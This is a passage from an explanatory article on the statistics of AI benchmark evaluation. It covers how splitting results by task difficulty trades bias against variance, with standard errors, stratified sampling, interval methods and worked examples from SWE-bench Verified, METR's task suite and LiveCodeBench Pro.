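# Splitting AI evaluation results by task difficulty: bias and variance in conditional estimates

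## What an evaluation score estimates

Developers and outside testers measure what an AI system can do by giving it a set of tasks (a benchmark) and counting how many it solves. They usually publish the result as a single percentage. But benchmark tasks can range from trivial to very hard, and an AI's success rate tends to fall as tasks get harder, so the single percentage may average very different rates. An evaluator can instead group the tasks by difficulty and report a success rate for each group.

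SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from real GitHub issues (requests to fix or change shared software). According to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard from a company that tests AIs, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash solves 79.6% of the tasks. It solves 87% of those that should take a software engineer less than 15 minutes, and 50% of those that should take one to four hours. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 has the same overall score but solves 76% of the one-to-four-hour tasks. Inkling Small ranks above both but solves only 43% of these longer tasks.

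| AI | All 500 tasks | Under 15 min (194) | 15 min–1 h (261) | 1–4 h (42) | Over 4 h (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling Small | 82.2% | 94% | 80% | 43% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.6% | 84% | 77% | 76% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 79.6% | 87% | 79% | 50% | 33% |

Vals AI no longer runs this benchmark on new releases because the best AIs now score around 97%. But the middle of the table still shows that someone who needs an AI for jobs of a few hours would choose badly if they went by the overall score.

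Splitting the results leaves fewer tasks in each group, though, which makes each rate less precise. The last column rests on three tasks, so Claude Sonnet 5's 67% there means two successes, and one more failure would have cut it to 33%. An evaluator deciding whether to split the results, and how finely, therefore has to weigh bias against variance. The overall score is a biased estimate of performance on the hard tasks, meaning that it errs in the same direction however often one repeats the evaluation. A very fine split gives the rate in each group a high variance, so it would change a lot from one sample of tasks to the next.

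### Tasks, runs and success rates

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines a notation for such evaluations, and a simplified version is enough here.

A task is a self-contained piece of work with a rule for deciding whether an attempt has succeeded. The work should also form a coherent whole. For example, METR, a research non-profit that measures AI capabilities, counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

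A task distribution, D, is a population of tasks, real or imagined, together with the frequency of each sort of task. The n tasks of a benchmark are a sample from it:

task 1, task 2, …, task n ~ D

A run is one attempt by the AI at one task. AIs usually generate their output partly at random, so two runs at the same task can end differently. For run r at task i,

Yᵢᵣ = 1 if the run succeeds, and 0 if it fails

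The success probability of the AI on task i is the chance that any one run at it succeeds:

pᵢ = Pr(Yᵢᵣ = 1)

Nobody observes pᵢ directly. What the evaluator sees is sᵢ, the share of the runs at task i that succeed, and with a single run per task sᵢ is either 0 or 1. The pooled score is the average of these shares over all the tasks together, whatever their difficulty:

S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

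The conditional success rate for group k is the probability of success on a task drawn at random from that group. With E for the average over the task distribution,

πₖ = E[pᵢ | task i belongs to group k]

The natural estimate of πₖ is Sₖ, the average of sᵢ over the benchmark's nₖ tasks in group k. A group can be a band of difficulty or a test condition, such as whether the AI has access to a certain tool. Nguyen and Fithian condition on the exact time a task takes a person, which turns the group rates into a smooth curve.

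Tasks with the same difficulty label can have very different success rates, so a conditional success rate of 50% does not mean that the AI has a 50% chance on every task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and succeeded on some runs but not others on the rest.

### The pooled score as a weighted average

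The pooled score and the group rates are tied together by simple arithmetic. Group k contributes nₖ × Sₖ successes to the total. Adding up the groups and dividing by n gives

S = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + …, where wₖ = nₖ / n

so the pooled score is the average of the group rates, each weighted by its share of the tasks. The rounded percentages for Gemini 3.6 Flash fit 169 successes out of 194, 207 out of 261, 21 out of 42 and 1 out of 3. The sum is then

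0.388 × 0.871 + 0.522 × 0.793 + 0.084 × 0.500 + 0.006 × 0.333 = 0.796

The one-to-four-hour tasks have a weight of 0.084, so an AI that went from failing all of them to solving all of them would gain 8.4 points on the pooled score. Going from 50% to 76% adds about two points, which slightly worse results on the short tasks can cancel. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash tie on the pooled score for this reason.

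The weights come from whoever assembled the benchmark. For SWE-bench Verified, human annotators estimated how long an engineer familiar with the code would need for each fix, and they put around 90% of the tasks under an hour, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI concludes that the benchmark tests whether an AI can make simple edits to a codebase. The same AI would get a different pooled score on a benchmark that had the same four groups in other proportions.

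### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

A score can stand for two different quantities, and evaluators often leave open which one they mean. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US standards institute NIST, separate them formally. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of tasks in the benchmark:

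B = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Generalized accuracy is performance on all the tasks of the same kind that could have been in the benchmark:

G = E[pᵢ], for a new task i from D

B is how well the AI does on these 500 tasks, and G is how well it would do on the next task of this sort. The pooled score S is a reasonable estimate of both, but with different uncertainty for each. With enough runs per task, an evaluator can estimate B as precisely as desired, while G stays uncertain because another sample of tasks might have been easier or harder. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, notes that two AIs may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

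The distinction matters more once the results are split by difficulty. A few dozen runs on each of the three longest tasks in SWE-bench Verified would establish how well Claude Sonnet 5 does on those three. But they would provide almost no evidence about how well it does on programming tasks that take more than four hours in general, which is nearly always what people want to know when they ask about hard tasks.

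Which questions count as "the same kind" is a matter of judgement. They could include the same question worded differently. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, took eight sub-tasks from two benchmarks whose questions other researchers had already rephrased, and gave the original and rephrased questions to seven small open-source AIs. In 38 of the 56 combinations, the score on the original wording differed systematically from the score across rephrasings, by up to 15 percentage points and in no consistent direction. They argue more broadly that a benchmark score is an inference about capability and presupposes some theory of what capability is.

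Grading also limits what a score estimates. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) discusses whether an AI that scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified could resolve 60% of real open-source issues. One reason for doubt is that the benchmark uses an automated grader, whereas in practice the people who maintain the software review each pull request (a proposed change to the code). As the title indicates, they would reject many of the changes that pass. Generalized accuracy covers only new tasks from D under the same grading, so more data from the benchmark will not show how well the AI does on work that people judge by other standards.

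### Standard error and the 95% interval

The standard error measures how far an estimate would typically stray from its target if someone repeated the evaluation with a fresh sample of tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions of a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger population, which makes generalized accuracy the target. For n independent tasks with one run each, the standard error of a success rate S is

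SE = √(S × (1 − S) / n)

and the 95% interval runs from S − 1.96 × SE to S + 1.96 × SE. If many evaluators each drew their own tasks and computed such an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

Gemini 3.6 Flash solved 21 of the 42 one-to-four-hour tasks. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 42) = 0.077, so the interval runs from 35% to 65%. The same formula gives a standard error of 0.018 for the model's pooled score, and an interval from 76% to 83%. The rate for the one-to-four-hour group is closer to what a buyer with long jobs wants to know, but its standard error is more than four times as large.

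Some differences between AIs are still unlikely to be due to chance alone. Claude Sonnet 5 leads Gemini 3.6 Flash by 26 points in that group, with a margin of error of about 20 points if the two results are treated as independent. However, this pair was chosen from 88 results for its large gap, and gaps chosen that way tend to shrink on new tasks. A smaller gap can fall within the margin of error even in a larger group. On *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 555 tasks in business software, Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tie at 81.26% overall but score 79.05% and 74.32% on the 148 hard tasks, a difference of seven tasks. The same rough calculation gives a margin of error of almost 10 points, about twice the gap. Miller recommends comparing two AIs task by task, which narrows the margin whenever the same tasks are hard for both.

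Many published results come without a margin of error. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, re-analysed a public leaderboard and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

Running the AI several times on each task helps only up to a point. With K runs per task, Miller shows that

variance of S = (variance of pᵢ between tasks + average variance between runs / K) / n

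where the variance is the square of the standard error. More runs shrink only the second term. If the success probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, four runs per task would halve the variance compared with one run, and no number of runs could remove more than two thirds of it. (For benchmark accuracy the first term drops out, since the tasks are fixed.) Real results can be less favourable still. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of runs by one AI at one task were unanimous, all successes or all failures. Their baseline fit, in which the runs are independent once the length of the task is known, predicts about 60%. A second run at the same task mostly repeats the news of the first.

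Tasks can be redundant in the same way. DROP, a reading benchmark, has many questions about each passage of text, and an AI that misreads a passage may get several of them wrong. Miller calculated a standard error for DROP that allows for this, and it was three times as large as the one from the simple formula.

### METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite is one of the clearest examples of an evaluation with a shortage of hard tasks. METR measures a task's difficulty by human time, the time a skilled person needs to complete it. It uses the suite to estimate an AI's time horizon, which is the human time at which the AI's estimated success rate equals a stated level, such as 50%.

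The suite grew out of 170 tasks that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put together from three sources:

- SWAA, 66 single-step tasks of 1 to 30 seconds;
- HCAST, 97 software tasks that range from one minute to 30 hours;
- RE-Bench, seven research problems in machine learning, each with a fixed rating of eight hours.

One of the shortest tasks, at three seconds, is to pick out the shell script from four file names. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run about thirty times faster. Some tasks have a graded score, which METR converts to a success or a failure by setting a threshold at the level of human performance.

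For version 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53. The resulting 228 tasks fall into 79 families of similar tasks, and results within a family tend to be correlated. To account for this, METR weights each task in its averages by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

The human times come from professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. Typically, about four of them attempt each task while being timed, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times (for two times, the square root of their product). For the 29% of tasks without usable timings, often because too few people succeeded, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. Long tasks are more likely to lack timings, and METR has measured times for only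 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

The suite has 31 long tasks, more than double the 14 in the earlier version. Five tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, and 82 take four minutes or less, according to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong. For an AI that succeeds half the time, with one run per task and all tasks independent, the simple formula gives a margin of 6.5 points either way on the whole suite, 18 points on the 31 long tasks and 44 points on the five longest. The true margins are wider because tasks in the same family are not independent.

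It is also not entirely clear what population these tasks represent. METR says that the revision showed the importance of defining the distribution of tasks, and that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different difficulty distribution than the old ones. For now, generalized accuracy on "eight-hour software tasks" therefore means accuracy on the kind of eight-hour task that METR can write and score automatically. According to the LessWrong post, the shortage of long tasks is easy to fix, given METR's funding. A METR researcher agreed in the comments that the shortage was a problem, but replied that long tasks are hard to make and that money is not the only obstacle. Another commenter estimated that the human timings for HCAST and RE-Bench, which are still incomplete, took several researcher-years of work.

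## Bias and variance when results are split by difficulty

An evaluator can estimate an AI's success rate on hard tasks from the hard tasks alone, from the hard and medium tasks together, or from the whole benchmark. Mean squared error, the average squared difference between an estimate and the true value, combines each estimate's bias and variance into one number.

### The error of a group's estimated rate

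Let T be an estimate of πₖ, the AI's true success rate on tasks from group k. Let E[T] be the average value of T over many repetitions of the evaluation with new tasks and new runs. The error of any one estimate has two parts:

T − πₖ = (T − E[T]) + (E[T] − πₖ)

The first part is random scatter, which averages zero. The second is the bias, which is the same in every repetition. Squaring the sum produces the two squares and a cross term, 2 × (T − E[T]) × (E[T] − πₖ). The cross term also averages zero, because the bias is a constant, and this leaves

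E[(T − πₖ)²] = E[(T − E[T])²] + (E[T] − πₖ)²

or, in words, mean squared error = variance + bias².

If T is the success rate on the group's own nₖ tasks, the bias is zero, so the error is all variance and equals πₖ(1 − πₖ)/nₖ with one run per task. If T comes from a merged group, the variance is usually smaller because the group has more tasks, but the bias is the difference between the merged group's true rate and πₖ.

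If a benchmark has 60 easy, 30 medium and 10 hard tasks, and an AI's true success rates on them are 90%, 60% and 20%, its pooled score will average 0.6 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%. The table compares two ways to estimate the success rate for each difficulty group. "Typical error" is the square root of the mean squared error, in percentage points.

| Group | True rate | Typical error, own tasks | Bias of pooled score | Typical error, pooled score |
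|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (60) | 90% | 3.9 | −16 | 16.4 |
| Medium (30) | 60% | 8.9 | +14 | 14.5 |
| Hard (10) | 20% | 12.6 | +54 | 54.1 |

The pooled score is a very poor estimate of the success rate on hard tasks. Nearly all of its error there is bias, which would be the same on a benchmark ten times as large with the same mix of tasks. Its standard error is only 3.8 points, so a 95% interval would run from about 67% to 81%, which looks precise but is far from the true rate of 20%. Merging the hard tasks with only the medium ones gives a rate of 50% and a typical error of 31 points, which is still far too large.

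The hard group's own estimate is the best one available, but it has high variance. Its standard error is about 13 points, so results of 10%, 20% and 30% are all quite likely, and about one evaluation in nine would show no successes.

### When a finer split pays

Suppose the evaluator can divide the ten hard tasks further, into five with a true rate of 25% and five with a true rate of 15%. If each group's rate is estimated from its own five tasks, the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 5) = 19.4 points for the first group and 16.0 points for the second. If the evaluator keeps the ten together, the estimate for each group is biased by 5 points, but the standard error falls to 12.5 points. The typical error is then √(5² + 12.5²) = 13.5 points for both groups, so merging gives more accurate estimates despite the bias.

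The point at which a split starts to pay follows from the same arithmetic. Take two groups of m tasks each, whose true rates differ by δ, and let σ be the standard deviation of one task's result (about the same in both groups). Then

- separate estimates have a mean squared error of σ²/m;
- a merged estimate has a bias of δ/2 in one direction or the other and a variance of σ²/2m, so its mean squared error is δ²/4 + σ²/2m.

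The separate estimates are better when σ²/m < δ²/4 + σ²/2m, which simplifies to

δ > σ√(2/m)

With one run per task, σ is 0.4 at a success rate of 20% or 80%. Two groups of five tasks are worth splitting only if their true rates differ by more than about 25 percentage points. For two groups of 50, the threshold falls to 8 points. For groups of unequal size, m₁ and m₂, the condition becomes δ > σ√(1/m₁ + 1/m₂). The right-hand side is the standard error of the observed difference between the groups, so splitting is worthwhile when the true difference is larger than this error.

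On SWE-bench Verified, the rule supports separating the 194 tasks that take under 15 minutes from the 261 that take 15 minutes to an hour. With σ = 0.4, the break-even difference is about 4 points, and Gemini 3.6 Flash's success rates on the two groups differ by 8 points. With σ = 0.5, reporting the three tasks over four hours separately from the 42 one-to-four-hour tasks would be justified only if their true success rates differed by at least 30 points. The observed differences for the three AIs discussed earlier are between 9 and 17 points.

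The true difference δ is unknown, and the observed difference tends to exaggerate it. The square of the observed difference averages δ² + 2σ²/m, so two groups with identical true rates will still show some gap. Subtracting 2σ²/m gives a fairer estimate of δ², and the observed gap then has to exceed √2 standard errors before a split looks worthwhile. For two groups of five tasks with σ = 0.4, the threshold is 36 points, so the groups must differ by at least two tasks.

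Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* splits results on 48 very hard maths problems by whether OpenAI has access to them. OpenAI has 28 of the problems and their solutions, and Epoch AI withholds the other 20. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 (31%), a record at the time. It solved 5 of the 28 shared problems (18%) and 10 of the 20 withheld ones (50%). Epoch AI concluded that there was no evidence of overfitting, since an AI trained on the shared problems should have done better on those. But the gap of 32 points is 2.4 times its standard error, so the two subsets probably differ, perhaps in difficulty, and the overall 31% may be a poor summary of either.

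Mean squared error treats overestimates and underestimates alike, but an evaluator may consider one worse than the other. Merging two groups biases the estimate upward for the harder one. An evaluator who mainly worries about overrating an AI on the hardest tasks could reasonably split earlier than the rule suggests and accept the extra noise. Another option is a shrinkage estimator, which gives an estimate between the group's own rate and the merged rate.

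### Task noise and run noise

σ has two sources, the choice of tasks and the randomness of each run. Miller's formula, in which extra runs per task shrink only the second, applies within a group just as it does to a whole benchmark.

A difficulty group might contain six tasks drawn from a population in which the AI has a 90% chance of success on half the tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. The average success rate in the population is then 50%. The variance between tasks is 0.4² = 0.16, and the variance between runs of the same task is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With one run per task, the standard error is √(0.25/6) = 20 points. Eight runs per task would reduce it to √((0.16 + 0.09/8)/6) = 17 points, and no number of runs would bring it below 16. Nine tasks with one run each would give a slightly smaller standard error than six tasks with eight runs each, with less than a fifth of the runs.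 Spreading the 48 runs over 48 different tasks would reduce the standard error to 7 points.

Repeated runs reduce the standard error much more when the tasks in a group are similar. If a difficulty label had separated the two kinds of task before the evaluation, the variance between tasks within each group would be zero. A group of three tasks that all have a 90% success probability has a standard error of 17 points with one run each and 6 points with eight. A good difficulty measure therefore also makes extra runs more worthwhile. Real difficulty labels are much cruder, and METR's mixed results for GPT-5 on tasks of similar length suggest that a lot of variance between tasks remains within a group.

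Miller advises against reducing run noise by lowering the AI's sampling temperature, which controls how random its output is. If the success probabilities on true-or-false questions were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a temperature of zero would round each of them to 0 or 1. This would eliminate the run noise but triple the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and further runs could no longer reduce the total variance. For multiple-choice questions that the AI answers without first reasoning in text, it is better to use the probability the AI assigns to the correct answer. This removes the run noise without changing the AI's behaviour, but it can't be used for long tasks with many steps.

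*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured both kinds of noise across more than 100,000 pairs of AIs on many benchmarks. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, task noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and run noise was larger at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same, which supports Miller's warning. Wang also found that the success probabilities of individual questions fit a U-shaped curve fairly well, with many questions close to 0 or 1. Under the particular curve Wang used, tasks and runs each contribute half the variance of a single AI's one-run result, so extra runs can remove at most half of it.

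Wang's main finding, that run noise was typically larger than task noise, is about differences between two AIs that attempt the same questions, so it does not contradict the six-task example. AIs of similar ability tend to find the same questions hard, so most of the task noise cancels in the difference, whereas the run noise of the two AIs adds up. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the standard error due to the choice of questions was usually less than half of that due to runs. For two versions of an AI trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth of that due to runs. More runs therefore help greatly to establish which of two similar AIs is better, but much less to establish how well either of them does on hard tasks.

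To separate run noise from the true variance between tasks in a particular group, an evaluator needs at least two runs per task. The observed success shares sᵢ vary between tasks partly because of run noise, so their variance overstates the true variance between tasks. Wang subtracts the expected excess. In a test on MATH500 with five runs per question, the uncorrected estimate of the task noise in a comparison was off by about 70% even with 2,000 questions. Adding questions doesn't remove the error because it affects every question in the same direction.

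Tasks that resemble each other reduce the information in a group further. If the tasks come from sources (such as templates or code repositories) with V tasks per source, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two tasks from the same source, the variance grows by a factor of about

1 + (V − 1)ρ

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how well formulas of this type predict the noise in real results. On GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of each of its school maths problems, a hundred problems from a hundred templates gave a standard deviation of 2.7 points, but a hundred problems from ten templates gave 9.2. ρ was about 0.74, so additional variants of a template added very little information. On SWE-bench Verified, with repositories as the sources, ρ was only 0.03 to 0.04 for a typical AI, and it dropped to 0.012 once Qiu removed the effect of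 task difficulty. Much of the similarity between tasks from the same repository therefore seems to be in how hard they are.

If the ten hard tasks in the example benchmark formed two families of five, with a correlation of ρ = 0.5 within each, the variance would triple and the standard error would rise from 13 to 22 points. The ten tasks would then provide about as much information as three independent ones. A group this small has too few families for the evaluator to estimate ρ from its own results. When Qiu drew 40 SWE-bench tasks from only two repositories and computed 95% intervals by resampling those repositories, the intervals contained the target 53% of the time, and with a single repository they never contained it. Taking ρ from the published results of ten other AIs on the same benchmark, and widening the ordinary interval accordingly, raised coverage to 94% or 95%.

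### How many tasks to put in each group

Difficulty groups also matter when an evaluator selects the tasks. If someone draws 100 tasks at random from a large pool that is 60% easy, 30% medium and 10% hard, the number of hard tasks will vary from draw to draw. About one draw in 17 has five or fewer hard tasks, which tends to make the AI's score too high. Stratified sampling removes this source of noise by fixing the number of tasks from each group in advance.

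The gain is easy to calculate. For a random draw, the variance of the pooled score has a part from differences within groups and a part from differences between them:

0.74 × 0.26 / 100 = (0.142 + 0.050) / 100

Here 0.142 is the weighted average of πₖ(1 − πₖ), and 0.050 is the variance of the three group rates around 74%. Fixing the mix of groups removes the 0.050, so the standard error falls from 4.4 to 3.8 points. A random draw would need about 135 tasks to be equally precise.

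Stratified sampling barely improves the hard group's estimate, because that estimate still rests on about ten tasks. Stratifying fixes the number of hard tasks in the sample, but chance still determines which ones are included.

Qiu's results show the same gain on real data. Across 129 AI systems, the score on 40 randomly chosen SWE-bench Verified tasks had a typical standard deviation of 7.1 points around the score on all 500. Reweighting the results afterwards to match the benchmark's mix of difficulty lowered this to about 5.5 points, cutting the variance by 40%. In a more extreme test on MATH-500, Qiu compared samples that kept the mix of subjects and levels fixed with samples that drew all their problems from only 12 of the 35 combinations of subject and level, so that the mix changed from draw to draw. The standard deviation was almost three times as large when the mix changed.

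The best number of tasks per group depends on which estimate the evaluator cares about. For the pooled score, the standard answer is Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. If group k makes up a share Wₖ of the population and has a standard deviation of σₖ, the variance of the weighted score is

W₁²σ₁²/n₁ + W₂²σ₂²/n₂ + W₃²σ₃²/n₃

Adding one task to group k reduces the variance of the overall estimate by roughly Wₖ²σₖ²/nₖ². At the best allocation, this reduction is the same for every group, because otherwise moving a task from one group to another would lower the variance. So nₖ should be proportional to Wₖσₖ, with more tasks in groups that are large or whose results vary a lot.

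To give every group's rate the same standard error, an evaluator should instead make nₖ proportional to σₖ², regardless of the group's size in the population. The next table applies both rules to the example, with 100 tasks and one run per task. Standard errors are in percentage points.

| Allocation | Easy / medium / hard tasks | Easy | Medium | Hard | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 60 / 30 / 10 | 3.9 | 8.9 | 12.6 | 3.8 |
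| Neyman | 49 / 40 / 11 | 4.3 | 7.7 | 12.1 | 3.7 |
| Equal precision | 18 / 49 / 33 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 4.8 |

Neyman allocation barely improves on proportional allocation here, and it adds only one hard task, because the hard group has little weight in the pooled score. The equal-precision allocation nearly halves the standard error for the hard tasks and raises the pooled score's standard error by one point. That seems worthwhile for most evaluations meant to find out what an AI can do at the limit of its ability. With this allocation, the pooled score must be weighted, since a plain average over the 100 tasks would be about 52% instead of 74%.

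Cost, however, is a reason to include fewer hard tasks. If a task in group k costs cₖ to make and run, the best allocation for the pooled score on a fixed budget makes nₖ proportional to Wₖσₖ/√cₖ. If hard tasks cost 16 times as much as easy ones, the ratio of hard to easy tasks should be a quarter of what it would be at equal cost. A benchmark designed to measure the pooled score efficiently can therefore have very few hard tasks. Both rules require a guess at σₖ before the evaluation, and the obvious source is earlier AIs' results on similar tasks.

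For a margin of 10 points either way at 95% confidence, a group needs

n = 1.96² × π(1 − π) / 0.10²

tasks, which is about 96 at a success rate of 50%, 62 at 20% or 80%, and 35 at 90%. A margin of 5 points takes four times as many. These figures assume independent tasks and one run each. SWE-bench Verified has enough tasks in its two easier groups, but its one-to-four-hour group and the long tasks in METR's suite fall short at most success rates.

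### Intervals for small groups

The formula S ± 1.96 × SE relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. This approximation can be very poor in small groups. The interval may include rates below 0% or above 100%, and its width is zero if the AI succeeds on every task or on none.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured the problem by simulation. They drew true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, simulated 200 evaluations for each rate with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, and counted how often various intervals contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained it only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results, also contained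 the true rate too rarely, while two other methods did well at every size.

The first is the Wilson interval. The normal approximation uses the standard error at the observed rate S, which is itself uncertain. The Wilson interval instead consists of every rate π that would put S within 1.96 of π's own standard errors:

(S − π)² ≤ 1.96² × π(1 − π) / n

Solving this for π gives two limits, which always lie between 0 and 1. The second method is Bayesian. It starts by assuming that all rates between 0 and 1 are equally likely, then updates on the data. After s successes and f failures, the probability distribution for the true rate is Beta(1 + s, 1 + f), and the interval contains its middle 95%.

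The simulation somewhat favors the Bayesian method, because the true rates were drawn from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated it with AIs that tend to do well or badly, and the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as those from the normal approximation. They decline to name a number of tasks above which the normal approximation is safe, and there is little reason to look for one, since the alternatives take one line of code and are no worse in large samples.

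LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, has so few hard problems that the choice of confidence interval matters. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) grades difficulty by the rating system of the contest site Codeforces, where a problem's rating is that of a contestant with a 50% chance of solving it. Easy problems are rated up to 2000 and hard ones above 3000, beyond the reach of more than 99.9% of participants. In the results published in June 2025, the best AI solved 83% of the easy problems and 53% of the medium ones. All 20 entries in the table scored between 8.5% and 83% on the easy problems but 0% on the hard ones, so the hard results can't be used to rank them.

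This changed within months. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on the hard problems from the third quarter of 2025. A comment below the post puts the number of problems at 15, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and adds that each of the four best earlier AIs had solved one. The three methods give these 95% intervals:

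| Method | 5 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 9% to 57% | −6% to 19% |
| Wilson | 15% to 58% | 1% to 30% |
| Bayesian | 15% to 59% | 2% to 30% |

GPT-5.2's true rate on such problems could therefore be anywhere from about one in seven to more than half. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked experts to forecast the best score on the hard problems, and their median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33%, so the experts were plainly too low, whatever its true rate. The score is weaker evidence about ability on hard programming problems in general. It makes a true rate below 14% unlikely, but it doesn't establish that GPT-5.2 had already reached a true rate of 33%.

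A single success on a hard problem can be very informative. Wang grants that nobody would object to a sample of one if an AI solved an important open problem. But an evaluator who sets only problems like that should expect to see no successes and learn very little. Wang argues that once AIs solve some of the problems in a hard group, the results for that group have to meet the same statistical standards as any others.

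### Differences between two AIs within a group

Comparing two AIs within a group brings in the noise of both. If their results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²)

which is about 1.4 times the standard error of either one. In a group of 42 tasks, two AIs that each succeed about half the time have standard errors of 7.7 points, and their difference has one of 10.9. For the difference to be as precise as a single rate, the group would need twice as many tasks.

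The task-by-task comparison that Miller recommends recovers some of this. If r is the correlation between the two AIs' results on the same tasks, the standard error becomes

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B))

With r = 0.5, the difference in the group of 42 has a standard error of 7.7 points, the same as for one AI alone. Wang similarly found that on most benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference was about equal to that of a single AI's score, so readers of a published table can use the single-score standard error to judge a gap quickly. But this rule comes from whole benchmarks, and pairing is likely to reduce the standard error less within a difficulty group.

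Two AIs partly agree across a benchmark because both do well on the easy tasks and badly on the hard ones, and a split by difficulty removes that source of agreement. Suppose two AIs have the same three group rates in the benchmark of 60, 30 and 10 tasks, and their results are otherwise unrelated. Over all 100 tasks the correlation is 0.050/0.192 = 0.26, so pairing removes about a quarter of the variance. Within each group the correlation is zero, so pairing does not reduce the variance. Tasks within a real group vary more in difficulty, so some correlation will usually remain, but an evaluator should compute it for each group rather than use the figure for the whole benchmark.

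Pairing removes task noise but leaves run noise, so it works best combined with repeated runs. Wang's example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one run per problem and no pairing, two typical AIs have to differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Either pairing or averaging over many runs lowers this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. If the noise per task were the same in a group of 15 tasks, the threshold would be about 36 points with neither method and 7 to 13 points with both.

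With one result per problem, a small group of problems gives only weak evidence of which AI is better, as GPT-5.2's lead on LiveCodeBench Pro shows. It solved five of the 15 hard problems and each of the best earlier AIs solved one, a gap of 27 points. A paired comparison depends on the problems that only one of the two AIs solved. If GPT-5.2 also solved the earlier AI's one problem, it won on four problems and lost on none. The paired formula then gives a standard error of 11 points, so the lead looks significant at 2.3 standard errors. But the formula is again a normal approximation. The sign test avoids this by calculating how often a fair coin would give a result at least as one-sided. Four tosses come out all heads or all tails one time in eight, well above the usual significance threshold of one in twenty. If GPT-5.2 failed on the earlier AI's problem, the count is five to one, which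 is even weaker evidence. Bowyer and colleagues found that paired intervals from the normal approximation contained the true difference far too rarely in small samples, and they recommend a Bayesian version that takes the pairing into account.

Testing whether one AI's lead is larger on hard tasks than on easy ones takes still more data. If an evaluator divides a benchmark into two equal halves, the estimated lead in each half has twice the variance of the overall estimate. Subtracting one half's lead from the other's doubles the variance again, so the standard error is twice that of the overall comparison. An evaluation with just enough tasks to detect an overall lead of 5 points could detect a difference in the lead between the two halves only if that difference were at least about 10 points.

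## Choosing the reference class and the weights

An evaluator needs a particular split in mind before applying the rule for when to split a group. But a task belongs to many groups at once, by length, subject, tools and so on, and an AI's success rate may be different in each. To predict success on a new task from past results, an evaluator has to pick one of these groups, which statisticians call the reference class. If the evaluator is instead combining several groups into one score, they must decide how much weight to give each.

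### The reference class problem

The logician John Venn described the difficulty of choosing a reference class in his nineteenth-century book *The Logic of Chance*. His example was the chance that John Smith, a consumptive Englishman aged fifty, would live to sixty-one. Englishmen, fifty-year-olds and consumptives all have different survival rates, and Smith belongs to all three classes. Each attribute of a person or event defines another possible class, and the number of attributes is indefinite.

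Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, named the problem and proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist (*The Theory of Probability*, 1949). For Smith, that class is consumptive Englishmen of fifty if there are enough records of them, and otherwise a broader one.

The words "narrowest" and "reliable" correspond to the two parts of the mean squared error. Let p be the AI's success probability on a new task, and let C be a class of tasks with an average success probability of π_C, from which the benchmark has n_C tasks. If the evaluator uses the observed success rate in C to predict p, then

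mean squared error = (π_C − p)² + σ²/n_C

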